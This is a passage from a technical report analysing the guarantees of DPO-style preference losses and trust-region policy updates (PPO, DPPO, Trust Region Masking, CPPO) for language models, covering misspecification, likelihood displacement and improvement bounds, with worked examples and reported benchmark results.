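Jia's second step guarantees that no round lowers the expected reward, as long as the true reward is among the candidates. As with the pessimistic rule earlier, this is because keeping the previous policy would give a gain of zero. The last policy is then at least as good as every earlier one, including the starting model. A regret bound alone does not show which round produced the good policy, or that any particular round improved on the one before. Jia's guarantee requires an exact solution to the search over policies and rewards. He notes that this search is generally intractable with neural networks, and the version he trains replaces it with alternating gradient steps on the policy and the reward model.

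Other methods also remove the dependence on existing data by gathering more. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) adds an exploration bonus to a constrained DPO-style objective, and its bound does not depend on the original dataset's coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) instead selects part of the data by a rule computed before training, so that the compared responses are informative about the whole range of possible rewards. With that selection, its hybrid version of DPO provably converges in two rounds, with no coverage coefficient in the bound.

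## What changes when a neural network is trained by gradient steps

The guarantees may not hold for a neural network trained by gradient steps, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses. The proofs assume that the best next-token distribution can be chosen separately at each prefix, and they describe the policy that minimises the loss. A neural network uses the same parameters at every prefix, so a change that helps at one prefix alters the probabilities at others. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum.

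### When the model cannot represent the best policy

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* analyses DPO for models that can express only some policies, and therefore only some implied rewards, β log(π/π_ref). If the judges' reward is not among them, DPO selects the implied reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. Expected reward does not affect this choice. Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the curved surface formed by the implied rewards, at a point that depends on the pair frequencies.

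The paper's example has three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0. The model cannot make both good responses more likely relative to the bad one, because raising one lowers the other. If most comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO raises θ to fit them, which makes the second response, the best one, less likely. The table gives the exact minimisers at β = 1, recalculated here.

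| Policy | θ | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 0 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, first–third pair ten times as frequent as the others | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |
| DPO, all pairs equally frequent | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| Direct maximisation of J | −1.00 | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

The example has unlimited data, Bradley–Terry judges, full coverage and perfect optimisation. When responses are single tokens, TDPO1 has the same loss as DPO, so its exact minimiser also has an average advantage of −0.10 at the prompt and violates the per-prefix condition. Making the pair frequencies equal does not always fix the problem, since from a reference with θ = 2 it lowers the expected reward from 0.90 to 0.87. Maximising J directly with an accurate reward cannot fail this way, because the reference is always one of the available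 policies.

The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction to the implied reward of each response in the data. The corrections may vary only in directions that leave the best available policy unchanged, at least for small moves away from the reference. They account for the part of the judges' reward that the model cannot represent. In the example, this rule gives the first two responses the same correction, so only θ can account for the difference between their rewards. AuxDPO therefore reaches θ = −0.5 and an expected reward of 1.20 regardless of the pair frequencies. The proof that AuxDPO finds the best available policy requires a large β, which is why θ stops short of −1 here.

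The paper reports experiments on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Before training, Llama 3.1-8B correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam. After training on general preference data, it correctly answered 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's lead was especially large when only a small part of the network was trainable, as expected if limited capacity were the problem. But exam accuracy is not the judges' reward, so these results do not show how often DPO lowers expected reward in practice.

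### Interference between prefixes

Shared parameters can make the per-prefix condition fail even when a model generates only two tokens. In an example constructed for this report, the reference model picks A or B first and then X or Y, each with probability one half. The rewards are 3 for AX, −1 for AY, 0 for BX and 2 for BY. X therefore has an advantage of +2 after A and −1 after B.

A network gives each token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. Suppose one parameter raises the logit of X after both A and B, the data contain nine times as many comparisons of AX with AY as of BX with BY, and β is 1. DPO and TDPO1 then have the same minimiser, which gives X a 90% probability after either first token. The minimiser's average advantage is +1.58 after A and −0.79 after B. With a separate parameter for each prefix, the averages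 would be +1.93 and +0.76.

The expected reward still rises by 0.40 if the new policy starts with A half the time, but it falls by 0.32 if the policy starts with B 80% of the time. Limiting the size of the update doesn't restore the condition, because any increase in X's logit makes the average advantage after B negative. In this model, only the reference satisfies the condition at both prefixes.

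### Likelihood displacement

A preference loss depends on the difference between two responses' scores, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred responses' average log-probability. Even DPO's exact solution can produce such a fall, so it does not by itself mean that training has failed. The harm depends on which responses gain the lost probability.

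Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with single-token responses, which rules out conflicts between examples. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants with the same meaning, such as "yes".

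Their explanation starts from how a network computes logits. The network represents the prefix as a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and each token has a vector of its own. A token's logit is the inner product of the two. Training on a pair moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If those tokens have similar meanings, most of what their vectors share cancels, and moving in the remaining direction may raise the logit of a token with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

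A one-dimensional version, constructed for this report, shows the effect. The token vectors are −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes", with higher numbers for more affirmative tokens. "No" minus "Never" is +1, so training on a preference for "No" over "Never" moves the model in the affirmative direction. The rewards are 1 for "No", 0 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes", β is 1, and judges compare only "No" with "Never".

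| Model after training | No | Never | Yes | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 |
| DPO or TDPO1, separate logit for each token | 78% | 14% | 8% | 0.70 |
| DPO or TDPO1, shared hidden number | 41% | 8% | 51% | −0.10 |
| TDPO2 with α = 0.5, shared hidden number | 56% | 17% | 27% | 0.30 |

The second and third rows fit the comparisons equally well because comparisons with "Yes" are missing. The network's structure determines which of the two solutions gradient descent reaches.

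For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, CHES. To compute it, they sum the hidden vectors along each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. Their analysis simplifies by treating hidden vectors as free parameters, but the score worked well in trained networks. They trained separately on groups of 512 comparisons with different scores, and on the UltraFeedback dataset the groups with higher scores always had larger falls in preferred log-probability. The number of edits separating the two responses, an earlier explanation for these falls, did not predict them.

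Razin and colleagues also trained models solely to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses that each model had generated. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so the model was usually learning to prefer one refusal to another. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a loss term that imitates the preferred responses also prevented it, though filtering raised refusal rates more. This is strong evidence that a lower preference loss can come with worse behaviour, although they think displacement is often benign in general instruction-following.

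### Why the preferred response loses probability

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a condition for a single DPO step. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the preferred and rejected log-probabilities. To first order, the preferred log-probability changes in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

so it falls when the gradients overlap by more than the squared length of the preferred one. They then consider two responses that differ in one token in the middle. In their simplified model, the tokens before the difference keep their probabilities and the preferred token at the difference gains. The identical tokens after it lose probability in the preferred response, because the two gradients there nearly cancel and leave a small push in the wrong direction. This result assumes that the model was already surer of those tokens after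 the preferred choice.

They tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred answer became more likely when the answers were one word long, but less likely when both answers ended in the same words. The longer the shared ending, the more the preferred answer's probability fell. Prefixes can therefore interfere with each other within a single comparison.

Another explanation is the push against rejected responses. At a prefix that only the rejected response passes through, lowering the probability of its next token raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. The most likely of these tokens gains most, even if nobody preferred it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, and *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces it in image-and-text models to rejected responses that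 are already easy to tell apart from good ones. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO update can move probability to a third response, particularly one that was already likely. However, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that the push also helps DPO generalise better than plain imitation.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, study exact solutions instead of gradient steps. The usual KL penalty sums over all responses, but they show that a penalty covering only the responses in the dataset leads to the same DPO loss. Each compared response contributes π_ref × t log t to this partial penalty, where t is its probability divided by its reference probability π_ref, and this contribution is lowest at t = 1/e. Therefore, if some response outside the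 dataset has a learned reward at least as high as those of the compared responses, every optimal policy under the partial penalty gives each compared response at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability.

Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1, and replaces DPO's log t with (log t)/t. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with the reference model's. The test also included χPO, the pessimistic method from the previous section.

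| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO reduced displacement but did not eliminate it, and it barely beat the reference model. One likely reason is that (log t)/t peaks at t = e, so the loss gives no incentive to make a preferred response more than about 2.7 times as likely as it is under the reference model. That is a tiny change for a response of many tokens.

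Other fixes act on the preferred response directly. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, methods with a term for raising its log-probability consistently raised it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) criticises one of them, DPOP, for penalising the model only after the preferred response has fallen below its reference probability. In image-and-text models, *ACPO* (2026) constrains the two responses differently. The preferred response's implied reward stayed near +10, while under DPO it rose and then fell to about +2. That is still positive, so in that test the preferred responses remained more likely under the DPO-trained model than under the reference model.

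Displacement matters most where few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) connects displacement to earlier reports that DPO weakens mathematical reasoning, where probability lost by a correct answer is likely to go to a wrong one.

### Whether the forward KL terms prevent it

TDPO's forward KL divergence grows when the policy abandons tokens that the reference often uses, so it might seem to protect against displacement. For TDPO1, the algebra suggests otherwise. Let Δ(z) be the change in a token's logit since the start of training. The normalising terms cancel, and the token's contribution to the TDPO1 score is

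β ( Δ(z) − E_ref[Δ] )

If a third token has a 10% probability under the reference and its logit rises by 5 at a prefix of the preferred response, the preferred token's probability falls by a factor of 15.7. At β = 1, DPO's score for the preferred response drops by 2.76, but TDPO1's drops by only 0.5, because the growing divergence offsets most of the drop. TDPO1 thus penalises this shift of probability to the third token much less than DPO does. It also rewards such a shift less at prefixes of the rejected response, so the overall effect can go either way.

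TDPO2 is more promising because of its stop-gradient. During updates, TDPO2 keeps DPO's full penalty for a leak along the preferred response, and its divergence term reduces the incentive for a leak along the rejected one. In the "No" and "Never" example, TDPO2 limited the damage, but "Yes" still rose from 10% to 27%. Zeng and colleagues did not derive a guarantee against displacement.

The evidence from trained models is indirect. Zhu and colleagues included TDPO in their comparison on three chat benchmarks, and it performed very close to DPO. If displacement was hurting DPO on those benchmarks, the forward KL terms helped little. But the scores do not measure whether the preferred responses lost probability under either method.

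### Convergence and early stopping

Papers use "convergence" for different results. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a corollary that DPO "converges" to the best policy describes only the global minimum of the loss and does not show that gradient descent reaches it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) studies repeated rounds of DPO in a model with normally distributed responses. After t rounds, the error in the average response is β/(β + 2tσ₀²) times its original size, where σ₀² is the initial variance. If β and σ₀² are both 1, ten rounds reduce the error to 1/21 of its original size. This result assumes that each round finds the exact minimiser.

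*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) analyses gradient steps. The error shrinks by a constant factor per step if the training pairs are drawn uniformly, and quadratically if the pairs are better chosen. The proofs cover only a model with a separate logit for every response.

The score formula above gives a somewhat more general result for TDPO1. If a model's logits are linear in its parameters, the score is also linear and the loss is convex, so gradient descent with small enough steps approaches the lowest loss the model can reach. With ideal data and a separate logit for each token at each prefix, it converges to the one-step policy. Convexity does not guarantee that the minimum is a good solution, and in the three-response example gradient descent approaches the bad one. The argument also does not cover deep networks, whose logits are not linear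 in their parameters. DPO's loss is generally not convex for responses of several tokens, because its normalising terms do not cancel.

Even for policy gradient, which raises expected reward directly, shared parameters make convergence hard to prove. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) describes convergence as an unsolved question for the standard method with shared features, even when the rewards are linear in those features. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves convergence to the best policy for single-step choices under further assumptions. The proof allows any constant step size, but with large steps the expected reward may not rise at every update. Convergence in the limit therefore does not guarantee that the model has improved when training stops.

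The same problem can occur with a preference loss under otherwise ideal conditions. In another example worked out here, three single-token responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and their probabilities under the reference model are 5%, 55% and 40%. Each response has its own logit, and β is 1. Of every 1,000 comparisons, 998 are between the two better responses, and each of the other two pairs appears once.

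| Stage of training | Reward 2 | Reward 1 | Reward 0 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 55% | 40% | 0.65 |
| After fitting the common pair | 10% | 41% | 49% | 0.61 |
| Exact minimiser | 16% | 66% | 18% | 0.99 |

Gradient descent first separates the best response from the middle one, and most of the probability that the middle response loses goes to the worst. By that point, more than 99% of the total decrease in the loss has already happened. A developer who stopped training when the loss levelled off would have a worse model than the reference, even though the exact minimiser is much better.

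Stopping training early often helps in practice. In Pipano and colleagues' test, DPO did best after one pass through the data, and its win rate fell steadily with further training. Real datasets usually label each pair only once, so a flexible model can keep lowering the loss by pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero. The loss then has no minimum, so the final policy depends on when training stops, and a theorem about the exact minimiser does not apply to it.

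### Using an ideal guarantee to guide design

A theorem about the exact minimiser can still help a designer choose a loss by ruling out those whose minimiser is worse than the reference. With such a loss, a larger network and more training may make the model worse. SquaredPO offers some support for this approach. Pipano and colleagues chose it by analysing optimal solutions, without modelling gradient descent, and it reduced displacement as they had predicted. But they tested win rates with only one model and one dataset, and they proved that their condition is necessary but not that it is sufficient. CHES filtering, which came from an analysis of gradient steps, had a clearer benefit for refusals.

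A task small enough to compute the exact minimiser would provide stronger evidence. If the theorem is a good guide, the trained policy should approach that minimiser as the network and dataset grow, and its expected reward should rise as it gets closer. For TDPO, researchers could also sample prefixes from the trained model, let the reference model complete them from different next tokens, and estimate how often the average advantage is negative. Comparing TDPO1 with DPO at the same divergence from the reference would show whether aiming for the one-step policy makes negative averages less frequent.

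Such tests need to use the version of the method that the theorem covers. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proposes two constrained methods, CPO and E-CPOC. It reports strong results for CPO, but the proof of equivalence to constrained reward maximisation is for E-CPOC, which still needs experimental validation.

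## Bounds for repeated token-level updates

In online training, the model writes a batch of responses, a checker or reward model scores them, and the software takes a few gradient steps without fully minimising the loss. The slightly changed model then writes the next batch. The old policy is now the one that wrote the latest batch, and it matches the original reference only in the first round. A useful guarantee has to cover one imperfect update and rely only on the old policy's responses.

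Trust-region bounds are meant for this situation. They subtract the largest possible error from the surrogate objective, which can be +0.8 when the true change is −0.8.

### The bound for a response of T tokens

Schulman and colleagues proved their bound for processes with discounted rewards. Their penalty contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is infinite when γ = 1. Text generation usually uses this setting, in which rewards are not discounted. A similar argument gives a finite penalty for responses of at most T tokens.

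Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The total variation distance D(s) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' next-token probabilities at prefix s. This is the share of probability that moves when one policy replaces the other. Let ε be the largest D(s) at any prefix the policies can reach. The true change and the surrogate are both averages of Ā(s), but over different prefixes.

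1. The old policy's advantages average to zero at every prefix, so Ā(s) comes entirely from the probability that moved. Advantages lie between −1 and 1, so Ā(s) lies between −2ε and 2ε.
2. We can match the two policies' random draws so that they choose the same token with probability at least 1 − ε at any shared prefix. By position t they have made t − 1 choices, so their prefixes differ with probability at most (t − 1)ε.
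3. Only differing prefixes cause an error, and there the two values of Ā are at most 4ε apart. The error at position t is therefore at most 4(t − 1)ε².

The sum 0 + 1 + … + (T − 1) is T(T − 1)/2, so

E_new[r] − E_old[r] ≥ L − 2T(T − 1)ε²

One factor of T counts the positions where the surrogate can be wrong. The other comes from the earlier choices that may have led the new policy to a different prefix.

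By Pinsker's inequality, ε² ≤ δ/2, where δ is the largest KL divergence at any prefix, so the penalty becomes T(T − 1)δ. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the divergence can be taken in either direction.

Schulman and colleagues' idealised algorithm maximises the right-hand side in every round. The right-hand side is zero for the old policy, so its maximum is never negative and the expected reward never falls. In the +0.8/−0.8 example, ε is 0.8 and T is 2, so the right-hand side is 0.8 − 2.56 = −1.76, and the algorithm would reject the update.

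### How small an update has to be

A bound is vacuous if it cannot prove improvement even in the most favourable case. Moving a share ε of the probability from the worst next token to the best gains at most ε, so the surrogate cannot exceed Tε. The penalty reaches that ceiling at

ε = 1/(2(T − 1))

and beyond this point no surrogate is large enough. This limit and the table were worked out here. Using the same observation in step 1 would halve the penalty and double the limit, but the limit would still shrink as responses get longer.

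| Largest change ε | Penalty, 100 tokens | Largest surrogate, 100 tokens | Penalty, 4,096 tokens | Largest surrogate, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 33.5 | 4.1 |
| 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.50 | 839 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 792 | 20 | 1.3 million | 819 |

At 100 tokens, an update can move up to about 0.5% of the probability at a prefix before the bound becomes vacuous, and at 4,096 tokens the limit is about 0.012%.

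Real errors can grow as fast as the penalty. Suppose a response receives a reward of 1 if it contains at most one mistake and 0 otherwise. The old policy never makes mistakes, and the new policy makes one with probability 0.001 at every token. The surrogate is exactly zero, because it measures the effect of one new token at a time while the old policy writes the rest, and a single mistake does not reduce the reward. The expected reward actually falls by 0.005 at 100 tokens and by 0.017 at 200, nearly four times as much. At 4,096 tokens it falls by 0.92, almost the entire reward.

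### Replacing the maximum with an average

A language model can reach too many prefixes to check them all, so Schulman and colleagues' practical method, TRPO, limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies averaged over prefixes sampled from the old policy. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* likewise states the bound with the maximum divergence over prefixes, then uses a batch average to make the problem tractable.

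The average divergence between the old and new policies can be small even when they differ greatly at a rare prefix. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. If the divergence is 1 at a prefix that the old policy reaches with probability p, and zero everywhere else, the average under the old policy is only p, but the new policy may reach that prefix far more often.

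Achiam showed that an average constraint can still limit how much reward an update loses. The old policy satisfies the constraint and has a surrogate of zero, so the best permitted policy has a surrogate of at least zero. Its reward can therefore fall by no more than the penalty. This does not prove a gain, and the penalty still depends on the largest average advantage at any prefix, which a sample may not reveal. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) accordingly describes trust-region steps as "usually" giving monotonic improvements.

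### Why PPO's clipping does not bound the divergence

PPO replaces the constraint with a simpler rule. For each sampled token, let ρ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With the common clipping range of 0.2, PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) A )

where A is the estimated advantage. Once ρ leaves the range in the direction that the advantage favours, the term stops contributing to the gradient.

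D(s) is connected to the trust region because it equals half the old policy's average of |ρ − 1|, and PPO checks |ρ − 1| one token at a time. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that a single token's ratio can misrepresent how much probability has moved. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. But PPO allows a common token's probability to fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which moves 19% of the probability, because the ratio is 0.81. That 19% goes to tokens that the old policy picks only 1% of the time in total, so PPO seldom samples them or checks their large ratios.

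Clipping also removes a token's term from the gradient, but updates for other tokens can still change that token's probability through the shared parameters. *Mirror Learning* (2022) concludes that PPO limits neither the KL divergence nor the ratios. Even if every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, D(s) could be as large as 0.1, which would make the penalty for 4,096 tokens about 335,000.

PPO has a different ideal guarantee. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that the clipped objective defines no formal trust region, but that the theory in *Mirror Learning* still gives it monotonic improvement. A short argument, adapted here to text, shows why. The clipped term is never larger than ρA, so its average at a prefix is at most Ā(s). The old policy scores zero at every prefix, so a policy that maximises the clipped objective separately at each prefix scores at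 least zero. It therefore has Ā(s) ≥ 0 everywhere, which is the per-prefix condition. This proof doesn't depend on the size of the update, but it needs exact advantages and a free choice of policy at every prefix, and a trained network has neither.

### Measuring the probability that moved

Qi and colleagues' alternative, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), tests an estimate of D(s) instead of the ratio. It drops a token's term if the estimate exceeds a threshold and the update would move that token's probability further from its value under the old policy.

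Their theory starts from an exact identity. Number the ratios ρ₁ to ρ_T along a response from the old policy. Then

E_new[r] − E_old[r] = L − Δ

Δ = E_old[ r(x, y) Σ_t (ρ_t − 1)(1 − ρ_{t+1} × … × ρ_T) ]

The proof replaces a response's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old policy, one token at a time. The surrogate is computed as if the old policy generated everything after token t, and the last bracket in Δ corrects for this. Bounding Δ gives the same penalty as before, 2T(T − 1)ε².

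A second bound replaces the maximum with an average. Let D̄ be the total of D(s) along a response, averaged over the old policy's responses. Then

E_new[r] − E_old[r] ≥ L − 4D̄

Qi and colleagues recommend this version for long responses because it has no factor of T². It is correct, but it can never prove an improvement. The reasoning behind the table shows that the surrogate is at most D̄, so the right-hand side is at most −3D̄. Qi and colleagues' lemma shows that the two policies' distributions over responses differ by at most D̄, so a reward between 0 and 1 cannot fall by more than D̄. The bound is therefore always weaker than this limit, which does not use the surrogate. Allowing rewards between −1 and 1 does not make the bound useful.

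DPPO also only approximates its premise, because it estimates D(s). The simplest estimate is the change in the sampled token's probability, which never exceeds the true distance and can be far smaller. If the sampled token keeps a probability of 10% while the other 90% moves from one token to another, the estimate is 0 but the true distance is 0.9. A second version tracks the 20 most likely tokens. In one run these held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps, so that estimate was close to the true distance.

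The thresholds are far too large for the bound to be informative. Most of the large runs used a threshold of 0.2 with responses of up to 16,384 tokens, and the penalty at the maximum length is about 21 million. A threshold of 0.2 even permits the fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.80 that motivated DPPO.

DPPO still worked well in training. Qi and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a learned reward and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares responses with a baseline's. By step 150, the length-adjusted win rate had risen from 59.4% to 80.9% with DPPO and to 77.1% with GRPO. DPPO's learned reward had risen from 51.3 to 70.3 by step 450, but later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval. This suggests errors in the learned reward, which no bound on that reward would reveal.

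### When sampling and training software disagree

So far the old policy has been a single, known policy, but in large training systems one program generates the responses and another computes the gradients. The two programs compute different probabilities even when they use the same parameters, and Li and colleagues explain that this is due to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different results, and the two programs use different orders and number formats.

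The differences are usually small, but some models magnify them. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which ones it selects, and a token's probability may then be 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. Developers also reuse a batch for several updates, and some systems keep generating text with outdated parameters, which adds to the mismatch. The training data are then off-policy, meaning they come from a different policy than the one being updated.

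Such a mismatch can make PPO's clipping ineffective. Suppose the sampling program gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training program gives it 0.9, so the ratio is 900. If the response scored below average, the minimum in PPO's objective is the unclipped term, and a rounding difference produces a very large gradient. Li and colleagues describe this failure, though they print the two probabilities swapped.

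Qi and colleagues tested the effect on 1,460 mathematics problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter starting model could already sometimes solve, so a stable method should approach 100% training accuracy. Methods with no limit on the update collapsed as the mismatch grew, while DPPO came close to 100%. Training also collapsed when they changed only one thing in DPPO, measuring distance from the old probabilities as recomputed by the training program instead of from the sampling program's probabilities. This fits the theory, which requires the old policy to be the one that produced the responses.

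To prevent collapse, it was enough to block updates that lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 in a response with a negative advantage. These never made up more than about 0.5% of updates. A limit of 0.8 was too loose to prevent collapse. The 0.5 limit is still a far weaker restriction than proving improvement would require.

The mismatch also prevents the bounds from successive rounds from being combined. The bound compares the new policy, as the training program computes it, with the old policy in the sampling program. But the sampling program generates the next batch with the new parameters, and its version of the new policy may earn less reward than the training program's version. A guarantee for repeated updates would need a separate limit on that difference in reward.

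### Trust Region Masking

Li and colleagues wanted a bound that remains useful for long responses. In their example, a response has 4,096 tokens and the largest KL divergence per token is 0.0001, which gives a classical penalty of 1,677. With the same divergence, the penalty at 100 tokens is already 0.99, when the maximum reward is 1, although they consider such bounds acceptable at around that length.

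Their improvements concern step 2 of the derivation, the chance that the two policies have reached different prefixes:

- This chance cannot exceed 100%, so the bound can cap it.
- KL divergences add up along a response, and by Pinsker's inequality the distance grows only as the square root of their sum. The penalty then grows as T^1.5.
- The prefixes can differ no more than the complete responses do. If D_seq is the total variation distance between the distributions over complete responses, the penalty is 4TεD_seq.

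Another version, the adaptive bound, uses the average change at each position and gives less weight to changes near the end. The table shows the penalties for Li and colleagues' example, where ε = 0.005, the KL divergence between complete responses is 0.01, and D_seq = 0.05.

| Bound | Penalty at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|
| Classical, from total variation | 839 |
| With the 100% cap | 79.9 |
| With the square-root growth | 24.7 |
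| With the distance between complete responses | 4.1 |

The result is vacuous in this illustration, although Li and colleagues call it the first non-vacuous guarantee for long responses. The distributions over responses differ by 0.05, so the reward cannot change by more than 0.05, whatever the value of the surrogate. Proving an improvement would require a surrogate above 4.1, but we estimate that it cannot exceed about 0.07, assuming token ratios stay near 1.

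The algorithm, Trust Region Masking, computes the KL divergence at every token of a sampled response and discards the whole response if any value exceeds a threshold. Discarding only the token that exceeds it would leave the two policies just as far apart, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that discarding the whole response does too. Their theorem assumes that the divergence is within the threshold at every reachable prefix, so the bound applies only when there is nothing to discard.

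Masking therefore tests the premise without enforcing it. Li and colleagues suggest monitoring whether the method keeps more than 70% of responses, but even one rejected response disproves the premise, because it contains a reachable prefix where the divergence is too large. The test also happens before the gradient step, which changes the policy again.

An appendix offers a guarantee without the premise. If the method rejects a share q of the old policy's responses, then

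E_new[r] − E_old[r] ≥ L_kept − B − q − D_seq

where L_kept is the surrogate on the accepted responses and B bounds its error. This cannot prove an improvement either. The true gain on accepted responses is at most D_seq, so L_kept is at most D_seq + B, and the right-hand side is at most −q.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics. Training stayed stable with a threshold of either 0.05 on the largest KL divergence or 0.001 on the response's average divergence. Looser thresholds of 0.1 and 0.002 each failed alone but worked when combined. The classical penalty for a divergence of 0.05 over 4,096 tokens is about 839,000, so these runs are evidence that the filter stabilises training, but not evidence for the theorem.

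Discarding whole responses removes long responses more often than short ones. If each token has a 0.01% chance of exceeding the threshold, the method keeps 99% of 100-token responses but only 66% of 4,096-token ones. Li and colleagues propose variants that normalise for length, because hard problems often need long solutions.

### Stricter limits on early tokens

An early change affects every later prefix, whereas a change to the last token affects none. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, put this into the error bound. If no prefix changes by more than ℓ, and u_t is the average change at position t, then for rewards between 0 and 1

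|Δ| ≤ 4ℓ Σ_t (T − t) u_t

Their method, Cumulative Prefix-divergence Policy Optimization (CPPO), adds two limits to DPPO's test. The first gives each position a weight that falls steadily from 1 to 0.8, so the permitted change grows from the threshold at the first token to 1.25 times the threshold at the last. The second is a budget for the average weighted change so far, so a response that has already drifted has less room for further changes.

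With a budget of b for that average, their theorem gives

E_new[r] − E_old[r] ≥ L − 2T(T − 1)ℓb

which replaces one of the two factors of ε with the smaller b. In the largest run the threshold was 0.2 and the minimum budget 0.02, and responses could reach about 16,000 tokens. With those values the penalty is one eighth of DPPO's, or roughly 2.7 million.

But a tighter budget also lowers the largest possible surrogate, to about Tb, so it does not make the bound easier to satisfy. The factor b cancels, and the bound can prove improvement only if ℓ is below roughly 1/(2T), much the same limit as before. This calculation, which is this report's own, suggests that the prefix budget is more useful for limiting damage than for proving gains.

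CPPO also approximates its premise, using the 20-token estimate, which Mao and colleagues say does not give the theorem's exact guarantee. The limits apply only to updates that move a sampled token away from the old policy, and dropping such an update does not undo the change that caused it to be dropped. For base models, the software also raises the budget to as much as twice its minimum when a response contains large changes, so that the rule does not suppress early exploration.

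Mao and colleagues compared the methods on problems from three years of the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem. For each method, they report the best checkpoint within the same number of training steps.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
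| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| Trust Region Masking, largest divergence | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Trust Region Masking, average divergence | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

The masking rule closest to Li and colleagues' theorem, which limits the largest divergence, did worst on the 30-billion-parameter model. This is evidence against the idea that following the theorem's premise more closely improves training. Mao and colleagues' results did support the theory's prediction about position, because the ordered thresholds scored higher than the same thresholds shuffled among positions. Either of CPPO's two limits alone also beat DPPO on the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

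### Other ways to measure the change

Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, extend the bound to a family of measures called f-divergences. Each one averages a convex function f of the ratio ρ under the old policy, with f(1) = 0. Total variation, KL and chi-squared all belong to the family. Cai and colleagues find the largest constant C for which

D(s)² ≤ D_f(s)/C

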